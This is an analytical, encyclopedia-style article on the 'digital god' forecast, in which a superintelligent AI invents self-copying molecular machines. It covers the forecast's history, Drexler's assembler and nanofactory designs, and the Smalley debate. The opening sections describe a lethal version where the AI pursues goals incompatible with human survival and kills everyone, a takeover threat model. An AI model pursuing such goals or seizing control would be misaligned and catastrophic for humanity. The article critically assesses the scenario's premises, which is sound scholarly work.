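# The "digital god" scenario: superintelligence, nanotechnology and rapid control of matter

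## What the scenario claims

The "digital god" scenario is a forecast about what a very capable artificial intelligence could do to the physical world. In outline, an AI system improves until it outclasses human scientists in every field. It works out how to build machines the size of large molecules and gets a laboratory to make a first, crude batch. The crude machines build better ones, the better ones copy themselves, and within days or months the AI directs enough machines to take apart and rebuild almost anything on the planet.

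In benevolent versions of the scenario, which include several novels about kindly AIs, the machines remove poisons from rivers and repair diseased cells from the inside. In lethal versions, the AI pursues a goal incompatible with human survival, and the machines kill everyone, perhaps before anyone has noticed that they exist. Both versions rely on the same engineering, because a device that can dismantle a pollutant can also dismantle living tissue. They differ in the goals of whoever directs the machines. A successful objection from physics would therefore count equally against both.

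The "digital god" label covers a loose group of novels, forecasts and online arguments, and no canonical text sets out the full scenario under this name. The writers disagree on many points, including whether anyone should want the outcome.

### Terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which covers a warning by Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, defines it in nearly the same way but adds that the AI improves itself. The word has also gained a much looser meaning in the United States, where President Donald Trump signed an order in 2026 that makes "superintelligence" the name for AI technology in general, according to 72news.ru's *Фантасты объяснили разницу в страхах перед ИИ в Китае и на Западе* (2026), a Russian summary of a New Scientist article. The looser meaning includes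 ordinary chatbots, so it doesn't help in following the argument.

Even the strict sense combines two ideas, which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of better quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. The distinction matters later on because a mind that is merely fast still has to wait for a slow experiment to finish.

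A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do AI research, and the improved systems then do it better. The term refers only to the AI's intelligence, and a takeoff could in principle happen inside a data centre without changing the world outside. The scenario therefore makes separate claims about how fast the AI becomes more intelligent and how fast it gains control of matter, and evidence about the first is little help in judging the second.

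Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal for building complex products by controlling where individual molecules react. In an ordinary flask, molecules collide at random, and the chemist influences the result by choosing conditions such as the ingredients and temperature. Drexler proposed using tiny machines to hold each reactive molecule and press it into place. The physicist Richard Jones, in *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines), describes the result as matter that has in effect become digital, with software specifying an object and machinery assembling it atom by atom.

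This idea is much narrower than the everyday sense of "nanotechnology", which covers almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. GreaterWrong's *Nanotechnology*, a reference page on a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, counts drug carriers and computer chips among the hundreds of applications of the broad field, and treats Drexler's version separately as highly speculative. Sales of products like these are not evidence for Drexler's version.

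Drexler's proposal centres on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular-scale device that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules. An assembler may be able to build copies of itself, but the definition does not require it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Such a lead need not involve AI or nanotechnology, and a government could hold it. In the digital god scenario, the AI usually holds the lead because it alone has assemblers.

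### The five premises

Stripped of its narrative, the scenario rests on five claims.

1. Machines far more capable than living cells are physically possible.
2. Existing tools are good enough to start on a path that reaches those machines.
3. Getting there is mainly a thinking problem, so a superintelligence could do it fast.
4. Once the machines exist, they multiply fast enough to matter at planetary scale.
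5. Whoever controls the machines can remake the world as it wishes.

The conclusion holds only if all of these claims are true. If physics allows nothing much better than a cell, the AI can still redesign organisms, which is alarming, but it has to work within the limits of biology, and its organisms must compete with existing ones for food. If better machines are possible but no series of workable steps leads to them from today's chemistry and microscopes, the AI can't build them. If a path exists but each step takes months of failed experiments, everyone else has time to react. If the machines work but copy themselves slowly or not at all, their owner has only the equivalent of a remarkable chemical plant. Even machines that copy themselves well could escape their owner's control or end up in a rival's hands, and the world could then change greatly in ways nobody intended.

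A little arithmetic shows how the uncertainty builds up. The probability that all five hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Someone who gives each factor an illustrative probability of 80 per cent ends up at about 33 per cent for the whole scenario. This method has a known problem, since any claim can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. The later factors are also conditional, so a person who has already granted that the machines are possible and that a path exists may reasonably become more confident about the rest.

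Rejecting one premise does not refute the other four. Jones's essay illustrates this by sorting the explanations for the slow progress of molecular nanotechnology into three groups, each of which affects the argument differently. Many proponents blame politics, saying that a conservative scientific establishment feared disruption and steered the money elsewhere. If so, all five premises could still be true. Jones doubts this explanation because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is very good for a scientist's career, and because an American dispute could not bind laboratories in China. A second explanation is that Drexler and his followers underestimated the practical difficulties. Jones listed six of these in 2005 and sees little progress on them since. This explanation weakens the claims that a path to the machines exists and that thinking is the main thing missing from it, but the machines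 could still be physically possible.

The third, more fundamental explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology. Jones accepts Drexler's point that cells prove sophisticated molecular machinery can exist. But they prove this only for machinery as good as a cell, and premise 1 requires something far better. Jones says that if the rigid, factory-like designs are the wrong way to work at the molecular scale, it is not clear that AI will help.

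Even if the scenario fails, a superintelligent AI could be dangerous without assemblers if it had ordinary robots or influence over people who have them. In April 2023, the LessWrong contributor avturchin made much the same point in the title of a post listed on GreaterWrong: "AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech".

### Where the idea came from

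Accounts of the physical half of the story usually begin with Richard Feynman's lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", given at Caltech on 29 December 1959. Feynman imagined an operator working a set of mechanical hands at one-quarter scale, which would build and run ten sets at one-sixteenth scale, and so on down, until perhaps a billion tiny factories worked in parallel. The smallest machines might do chemistry by putting atoms where the chemist wanted them. He also warned that the tools would need redesigning at smaller sizes, where gravity matters less and the attraction between surfaces matters more. The anthropologist Chris Toumey later counted citations and found that the lecture had negligible influence for twenty years, so the habit of dating nanotechnology from 1959 is largely hindsight. Drexler came across the lecture in 1980, and in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986)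 he replaced the human operator with computers and had the factories make more of themselves. Feynman had planned for a large but fixed number of machines, whereas Drexler's would multiply until the raw material or energy ran out, which is the source of premise 4, about multiplication at planetary scale.

The other half concerns minds. Alan Turing ended a 1951 lecture, in a passage reproduced in Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), by predicting that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence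 explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, who quoted Good at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two. He expected rapid change because thinking replaces slower kinds of trial. Natural selection tests animals by letting them live or die, whereas people run "what if" trials in their heads thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would run them faster still. Premise 3, that the work is mainly thinking, applies the same argument to chemistry. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that mental trials are only as reliable as the thinker's model of the world.

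Vinge already knew Drexler's work and credited him with "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined superintelligence and nanotechnology into one programme in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). An AI is software and needs some way to act on matter. In Kurzweil's account, as Soft Machines explains, Drexler's nanotechnology provides it. Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, superhuman AI in 2029 and the Singularity, the point beyond which change is too rapid to foresee, in 2045. On this timetable, people would develop the nanotechnology without superhuman help. Its date has now passed, and Jones calls Drexler's programme largely unrealised, while AI has advanced rapidly. Enthusiasts have responded by reversing the order, so that the AI arrives first and invents the nanotechnology. Their version depends far more on premise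 3 than Kurzweil's did.

The best-known lethal version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has posted about molecular nanotechnology since at least August 2007. He argued that an "unfriendly" AI, one whose goals conflict with human welfare, could cause a catastrophe if it had unrestricted access to nanotechnology. He later sketched a way to build the first nanomachines using made-to-order proteins.

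### The phrase "digital god"

Elon Musk did the most to spread the phrase "digital god", which he used to describe superintelligence rather than control of matter. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson about late-night conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had seemed to want "digital superintelligence, basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Elon Musk Claims Google Co-Founder Is Building a "Digital God"*). The "if you will" suggests that the phrase was Musk's own description of what he took Page to believe, but people sharing the clip soon presented it as something Page had told him. Fortune (2023) added to the confusion by inserting the word "become" into the remark, which makes it sound as though Page hoped to turn into a god himself.

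Page's views are better documented than the phrase, though still only at second hand. In *Life 3.0*, as recalled in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page argues that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Musk gave a harsher account in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his claim that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life-forms. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that Page thought human extinction would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk is hostile to Page, and the book is better evidence. In both accounts, Page is talking about who should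 inherit the future, not about assemblers.

Musk has since used the phrase himself. In a November 2023 interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin, transcribed by Rev (2023), he joked that an AI model's weights (the values that training adjusts) are just a file of numbers, "and that's our digital god". When Sorkin asked about copyright lawsuits against AI companies, Musk replied that digital God would be here before the courts had decided them, and that he would ask it. He seems to have meant an AI smarter than the smartest human, which he said was less than three years away.

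Critics use this language as an accusation. In their newsletters, joebot (*Countdown to Gigadeath*) and Mawyer (*They Aren't Building Machines Anymore. They're Building god*) say the technology industry is trying to manufacture a deity, and Mawyer objects on Christian grounds. Similar complaints come from inside the industry. Mark Zuckerberg said of some people in AI that it is almost as if they think they are "creating God or something" (quoted in The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*). Hogg (2025) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, sees a "very religious" fascination at work. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the political argument that predictions of "machine godhood" draw attention away from people harmed by existing algorithms and strengthen those who want to talk about extinction.

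These criticisms may well explain why the scenario appeals to its proponents. They don't show whether the five premises are true, because a forecast that resembles a religious story can still be right or wrong about chemistry. The resemblance may also be specific to some cultures. The writer Annalee Newitz, whose article 72news.ru summarises, argues that the idea of superintelligence repeats a Christian picture of an almighty God who governs through a class of priests. The Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that gods in his tradition are more like powerful neighbours with official duties, so Chinese readers see AI as something like a tool, a bureaucrat or a member of the family. Chen thinks the deepest fear in China is of being late to another industrial revolution.

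## The machines Drexler proposed

Premise 1 is that machines far more capable than living cells are physically possible. Drexler made most of the engineering case for it over eleven years, in a journal paper, a popular book and a technical book. The machine he proposed changed from a free-floating device smaller than a cell in 1986 to a factory that would fit on a desk by 1992. Much of the argument among admirers and critics is still about the 1986 version.

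### Proteins as the first tools

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, pointed out that the usual ways of making small things, such as etching and carving, handle atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter causes defects as the parts shrink. Cells avoid this problem by building up from single molecules, and Drexler proposed using their machinery. Genetic engineers could already get bacteria to make new proteins by writing the instructions in DNA, so anyone who could design a protein chain that folded into a useful shape could have bacteria make parts for a molecular machine. The parts might even assemble themselves. The ribosome, the structure in every cell that makes proteins, contains more than fifty separate protein molecules, and they assemble on their own when mixed in a test tube.

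The obvious obstacle was that chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that an engineer doesn't need to. Natural selection requires only that a protein fold reliably, and random mutations reduce its stability until it barely does, which makes the folding of natural proteins hard to predict. A designer can choose proteins that fold more predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, the units of a protein, has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 of them folded predictably, 10^600 would still be available. Chemists soon supported his argument by designing a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch while the prediction problem was still unsolved. Drexler cited it in a 1988 note. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

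Protein machines need water and mild temperatures, so Drexler wanted them only as a first generation. They would build successors out of compact solids with strong bonds running in all three dimensions. The successors could work in a vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and could handle reactive molecules that water would destroy. According to Drexler, a sceptic had to argue either that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation.

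Protein design has since become ordinary laboratory work, and cells are full of complex protein machines, so the dispute is about the third position. Drexler offered less support for this step. He noted that enzymes already hold molecules in place while bonds form, and that organic chemists already make rigid, strained and cage-like molecules, and he inferred that a machine combining the two abilities could make large solid parts. He openly argued by analogy, pointing out that nobody demands proof that a zirconium clock would work. But people trust the zirconium clock because they have made many clocks from other metals, and no one had made any machine of the second kind.

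### The assembler of 1986

In *Engines of Creation*, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler named the second-generation machine the assembler and promised that it would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". Freitas and Merkle (2004), two of his closest allies, quote his description at length in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In it, the assembler is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. The whole device contains about a million atoms, enough for up to ten thousand moving parts. A reader behind the box pulls a molecular tape through, and bumps on the tape trigger the arm's movements, much as punched cards controlled looms. Conveyors bring in energy and fresh molecules. With extra arms, chemical processors and a simple computer, the device could also copy itself. Drexler estimated that this larger version would need fewer than 150 million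 atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe.

He also answered the standard physical objections. Quantum uncertainty blurs electrons, but an atom's heavy nucleus keeps the atom fairly well in place. Heat makes everything vibrate, but some cells still copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because enzymes proofread the copy. Radiation breaks bonds, but a tiny machine is less likely to be hit, and cells repair or replace what breaks. Each reply relies on cells facing the same problem and continuing to work, which is weaker evidence for dry, rigid machines that have no natural counterpart.

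Drexler expected these developments to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years". Counted from 1986, his window closes in 2036.

### One cycle of mechanosynthesis

The assembler's basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means forming bonds by pressing reactive molecules into place. Drexler illustrated the need for it with a lumpy molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist who wants to replace one particular hydrogen, say five up and three across from a certain bump, can rarely do it by stirring in reagents, because the reagents would also react at many similar sites. A machine could choose the site by its position.

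1. Bind. A molecular tool, with a handle at one end, picks up a reactive fragment of a few atoms.
2. Position. The arm clamps the handle and moves the fragment to the chosen site. In the mature designs this happens in a vacuum, so there is nothing else nearby for the fragment to react with.
3. Bond. The arm presses the fragment against the workpiece. The push does some of the work that heat does in a flask, and a bond forms.
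4. Withdraw. The arm pulls back. The fragment stays behind only if it now holds to the workpiece more strongly than to the tool, so the tool's own chemistry has to be right.
5. Recharge. The spent tool travels down a tube inside the arm, a loaded one comes up, and machinery elsewhere reloads the old one.

In a 1991 popular account, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler imagined watching the arm work, slowed down more than 400 million times. The arm appears huge and almost motionless. Two atoms snap into place with a twitch, and a few minutes pass before the next pair. At true speed, the arm completes about a million operations a second.

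A ribosome does something similar, but it can only add amino acids to the end of a chain. An assembler would use many kinds of fragment and attach them anywhere on a solid object. Drexler also stressed that strong bonds either form or don't, so small inaccuracies cannot add up along a production line as they can in a car factory. But a fragment can still bond one site over, which leaves a permanent defect unless some other mechanism finds and removes it.

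### Speed and stiffness

Drexler's arm could perform a million operations a second because it is so small. It is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so at the same speed it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. A million movements a second would be equivalent to a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some enzymes already process nearly a million molecules a second, without conveyors to deliver them.

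The same rule makes small machines productive for their weight. Suppose an engineer replaces one machine with eight copies at half the length, which fill the same space. Each copy handles parts with an eighth of the mass, so together they move as much material per stroke as the original. Each stroke takes half the time, so output doubles. If the shrinking continues to molecular size, a machine can handle its own weight of material in seconds.

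Accuracy is harder. At room temperature every structure vibrates, and the vibration of a molecular arm can be as large as the atoms it is trying to place. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the classical formula for the spread in the tip's position:

σ² = kT / k_s

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness, the force needed per unit of distance to push the tip off target. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a typical wobble of 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tip stays well within its site. At 0.1 newtons per metre the wobble is 0.2 nanometres, and the arm would often hit the wrong atom.

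Stiffness affects the error rate much more steeply than it affects the wobble. The relative likelihood of finding the tip a distance d off target is exp(−k_s d² / 2kT). For one carbon spacing and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, it is between one and two in a trillion. Halving the stiffness raises it to about one in a million. Drexler therefore wanted diamondoid parts and made the arms in his designs short and thick. Doubling the width of a rod makes it sixteen times harder to bend, and doubling its length makes it eight times easier. In Drexler's circle, "diamondoid" means any very stiff, densely bonded material like diamond, though chemists use the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

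### A kilogram of carbon

Even a fast and accurate arm would take far too long to build anything large enough to hold by itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. An arm that places a million atoms a second would need 5 × 10^19 seconds, or about 1.6 trillion years, which is more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Finishing the kilogram in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10^16 arms working at once.

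Freitas describes a diamondoid arm of about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, controls and power supply. At that size, 1.4 × 10^16 arms would contain little more than a gram of carbon. The difficulty is making them. A single arm that built all the others one after another, at four seconds each, would take about 1.8 billion years. If every new arm helped build more, 54 rounds of doubling would be enough.

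So the idea depends on machines that make more machines, or on some other equally powerful method of mass production. Without such multiplication, mechanosynthesis would be a laboratory technique for making tiny amounts of material. Multiplication is also why Drexler's followers expect low prices. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this to a potato, which contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins but costs less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes.

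### From roaming assemblers to nanofactories

*Engines* solved the multiplication problem with free-floating assemblers that copied themselves in a bath of chemicals. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) instead used a nanofactory, a fixed plant full of molecular-scale machine tools that each do one job. The book began as notes for a course he taught at Stanford in 1988, and early versions of some chapters formed his 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT. It is the main technical source for later work on the subject. Its early chapters cover thermal vibration, placement errors, radiation damage and friction. Later chapters analyse bearings, gears, pumps, motors and mechanical computers, then whole manufacturing systems.

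Freitas and Merkle describe how the factory would run. Small organic molecules arrive dissolved in a liquid, and sorting mechanisms pick out the right ones and orient them. Mills, which are systems of belts and rollers, then press the same fragment onto the same spot of one workpiece after another, making standard blocks up to a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Programmable arms join the blocks into larger blocks, and bigger, slower arms join those, for ten stages in all. After about an hour, the factory has made a product that weighs about a kilogram and is 20 centimetres across. Repeated joining takes few stages to get from molecules to large objects. If each piece consists of a thousand smaller pieces, ten levels separate a molecule from a car.

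Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the risks of the technology, lists the performance figures from *Nanosystems*.

| Capability | Claimed figure | Everyday equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Placing reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometres | slightly less than the width of an atom |
| Assembling a 1 kg object | under 10,000 seconds | under three hours |
| Strength of large components | over 50 gigapascals | roughly 25 times strong steel wire |
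| Computing | 10^16 instructions per second per watt | ten million billion instructions a second on the power of a small torch bulb |
| Doubling the stock of production equipment | under 10,000 seconds | under three hours |

Drexler explained the change in a letter that opens the 2006 edition of *Engines*. He wrote that further study had convinced him that tiny self-copying machines were "needlessly complex and inefficient" and that nobody needed to build them. Every roaming assembler has to carry its own complete set of equipment, including a computer and a full copy of its instructions. Factory machines can share power, instructions and cooling, and none of them needs to be able to make everything.

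By then Drexler had a second reason to prefer desktop factories to microscopic replicators: they were easier to defend. The public had come to imagine bug-like "nanobots" that would eat the world, and he blamed the resulting embarrassment for making his whole subject taboo among American research funders. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, "Safe exponential manufacturing", for the advantages of desktop factories. But the technical argument came first, since *Nanosystems* appeared well before the worst of the controversy.

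The break was less complete than the letter suggests. As Freitas and Merkle point out, *Nanosystems* also contains a sketch of a small assembler that floats in liquid and has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. The sketch is in the chapter on how the factory might be built, so Drexler gave up the roaming assembler as a goal but kept a simple version of it as a possible intermediate step.

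A nanofactory could still copy itself. If a one-kilogram nanofactory can produce all of its own parts, it can produce a second nanofactory in about an hour. But it depends on prepared chemicals, a power supply and someone or something to set up each new unit, whereas the nanobot of popular accounts gets its materials and energy from its surroundings. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his analysis of factories was on firmer ground than his analysis of small mobile assemblers, the kind of machine the more frightening stories require.

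### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of the case for premise 1 in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that the machines are less fantastic than they sound. Algae are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves. They contain ribosomes, which will build any protein they are given instructions for. Ribosomes can also indirectly produce things that are not protein, because some of the proteins they build are enzymes that make materials such as bone and wood.

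They then argue that cells are only a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a slow and limited way to design things. Even a mutation that raises an organism's reproductive success by 3 per cent, which is a lot, has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes 768 generations on average when it does. Evolution also has to pass through intermediate forms that are each useful. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up, about fifteen feet in all, because that route made sense in fish and no single mutation can straighten it. Freely rotating wheels appear to have evolved just three times, always at molecular scale. A molecular arm for placing atoms would be even harder to evolve, because a half-built one does nothing for the cell that carries it.

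A protein's backbone has strong bonds, but the chain keeps its folded shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to static cling. They think evolution favoured this weakness because a mutation in a loosely held molecule often yields a slightly different molecule that still works, giving natural selection variants to act on, whereas a change to a rigid molecule would more often achieve nothing. Strong materials such as wood and bone are special cases. The individual bonds in wood are about as strong as those in diamond, but diamond is far stronger overall because it has many more of them, arranged in a regular lattice.

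This is a good argument against the view that no arrangement of matter can outperform cells. Drexler had made its main point in 1981, when he noted that the reasoning behind that view would also prove bone better than graphite composite and nerves faster than wires. Engineers have outperformed biology so often that anyone who says they can't do it again should bear the burden of proof.

These examples have a weakness, though, because human machines usually win by doing one thing very well and leaving repair, fuelling and reproduction to the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that aircraft carry ten thousand times the load of the strongest birds, but aircraft also need airports, refineries and factories on several continents, and they don't reproduce. An assembler or nanofactory has to be better than a cell at making things, and it also has to be able to make copies of itself.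 Nothing people have built comes near a cell at doing both. The softness of the cell's machinery may also be more than an accident of evolution, since Jones and others think it suits machinery that works in warm water.

Yudkowsky and Soares also go beyond Drexler's best-supported design by describing self-copying machines "in the vein of" *Nanosystems* that live on sunlight and air and spread across the planet. The factory Drexler analysed in most detail stays in one place and takes in prepared organic chemicals. A machine that gathers its own carbon from the air, powers itself and survives outdoors would need much more equipment. Plants do all of this, so no law of physics forbids it, but the calculations for the factory do not cover it.

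### An artificial red blood cell

The best test case for the lower-bound argument is a replacement for the red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. Freitas has spent much of his career on the medical uses of Drexler's ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares use his design to ask how close biology comes to the limit at a function it has performed for over a billion years.

A natural red cell holds about 280 million molecules of haemoglobin, the protein that binds oxygen. Freitas's substitute is a hard sphere one micron across that stores oxygen as compressed gas. He calculated that a vessel of this size, made from a single crystal of diamond or corundum (the mineral in sapphire), would withstand 100,000 atmospheres. His design uses only 1,000, which leaves a hundredfold safety margin. The sphere also has pumps, sensors and a mechanical computer, and it runs on glucose from the blood.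 By his figures, it delivers 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues per unit of volume as a natural red cell. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours.

A rough calculation supports the figure of 236 times. Each haemoglobin molecule binds four oxygen molecules, so a full red cell carries about 1.1 billion oxygen molecules in about 90 cubic microns. Oxygen gas at 1,000 atmospheres contains roughly a thousand times as many per cubic micron, so the final figure leaves plenty of room for walls and machinery.

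Other parts of the design have much less support. Freitas dealt with the body's reaction to trillions of foreign particles by noting that diamond surfaces are fairly inert and that some medical devices already have diamond-like coatings. But immune systems and clotting have surprised the makers of much simpler implants. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that the exact design would fail, and they add that building such cells is "another matter entirely". They conclude only that biology is nowhere near the limit for carrying oxygen and that some much better device is probably possible, which seems right. However, an oxygen tank is one of the easier things to improve because its performance depends mostly on the strength of its walls, while a machine that builds other machines depends on thousands of chemical steps all going well.

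### What exploratory engineering can show

Freitas and Drexler were both doing what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, or, in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, theoretical applied science. The aim is to show from known physics that a machine could work before anyone can build it. The engineer chooses a design that is easy to analyse, even if it is far from the best, assumes the worst wherever the facts are uncertain, and checks whether it still performs well. If it does, a better design should too. Drexler, for example, designed his computers around sliding diamond rods because in 1992 the rods were easier to analyse than electronics at that scale.

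The method can establish a lower bound on what is possible, but the bound is only as reliable as the model, and the safety margin doesn't account for effects that nobody thought to include. An assumption that is cautious for a lower bound can also make an upper bound too low. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine, which made his task harder and his result safer. Freitas later used the same assumption to estimate the fastest rate at which self-copying machines could spread. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this made his upper limit too low, because the imagined machines had to carry heavy shielding.

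The most careful outside review of Drexler's calculations, conducted by a committee of the US National Academies at the request of Congress, reached a mixed verdict in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee did not identify specific technical errors. It also concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run or how efficient they would be. It recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to the laboratory. Drexler welcomed the report as the first informed judgement in twenty years, after several prominent scientists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, had called the whole idea impossible. But the committee would not vouch for the quantities in the table above, and premise 1 needs at least some of them to be roughly right.

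Another objection is that a calculated design does not show how to build the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, a molecule that is easy to describe but hard to make. The problem is acute for the nanofactory because only a nanofactory, or something close to one, could produce its parts. *Nanosystems* addresses this in two of its sixteen chapters. Drexler reasons backwards from the finished factory to a smaller and simpler system that could build it, then to a softer one that works in liquid, and so on down to things that chemists might make with known methods. This sequence is useful for planning, but it only becomes evidence that the factory can be built as people complete the steps, the most important of which is using a soft machine to make the first rigid one.

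Supporters of the programme accept much of this. The paper *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* opens by stating that a great many challenges stand in the way of demonstrating feasibility. Drexler was more confident in *Engines*, where he wrote that assemblers "definitely are feasible".

Drexler now proposes more gradual methods for equally ambitious goals, starting with soft materials such as protein and DNA. He told Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a machine able to make every possible object, a limit that *Engines* had also acknowledged. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015), a talk to the US Department of Energy, presented the idea as "molecular additive manufacturing", a relative of 3D printing. Early devices would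 position ready-made molecular blocks, and later ones would use a wider range of blocks and reactions. One attraction was that a programmable positioning device could speed up research by running through experiments quickly.

More recently he has promoted MSEP.one, open-source software for designing atomically precise machinery, and has started calling the field "generative nanotechnology". He hopes volunteers will build a shared library of parts large enough for someone to design a complete factory on a computer. Critics would then have to argue with chemists about how well a particular factory would work, instead of dismissing the idea in general. At launch the software handled diamondoid designs, which nobody has the tools to build, but not yet the protein and DNA structures that laboratories can already make.

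## Objections from physics and chemistry

For several years after *Engines of Creation* came out, people argued about what assemblers would do to the world but seldom asked whether chemistry allowed them. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) was an early exception, and addressed the question under the heading "Chemistry says it can't happen". Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, made the most famous attempt to show that premise 1 is false. He had a stake in the answer, because he was a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology and thought that stories about runaway nanobots could reduce public support for it.

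### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley published two objections in Scientific American in September 2001. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. The atoms around a forming bond all affect one another, so he reasoned that an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each one. But manipulators are also made of atoms, and that many would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom that bonds to a manipulator strongly enough to be lifted will often stay attached when it should be released.

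Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied the same year. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can sit on a fixed surface while a single tool brings the other to it. They agreed that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason it should spoil all of them. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because ribosomes build proteins without running into either.

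*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), in the chemists' magazine C&EN, introduced four letters that continued the argument. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. Drexler's own machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place. One of his designs, illustrated beside the letters, shows how he hoped to deal with stickiness. A tool carries a carbon atom on the end of a double bond and pushes it into a strained spot on the workpiece. The tool then twists 90 degrees, breaking one half of the double bond, and pulls away, breaking the other.

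Drexler had also written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so cannot build anything that water would destroy. Living things make many materials, but no organism makes steel, titanium or crystalline silicon. Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used enzymes. Otherwise, they would need an equally selective chemistry that worked without water, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

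Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Water helps enzymes partly by surrounding the reacting molecules with charges that help them react, and he proposed fixing suitable groups of atoms next to the reaction site to provide the same help. Holding two molecules in the right alignment would also speed up their reaction, because they would vibrate against each other in that position more than a trillion times a second. Keeping them away from other molecules would prevent most side reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer could choose a different reaction or a different product.

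Smalley thought this last step assumed what Drexler had to prove. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the one you want, because the atoms have to move along a particular path in many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

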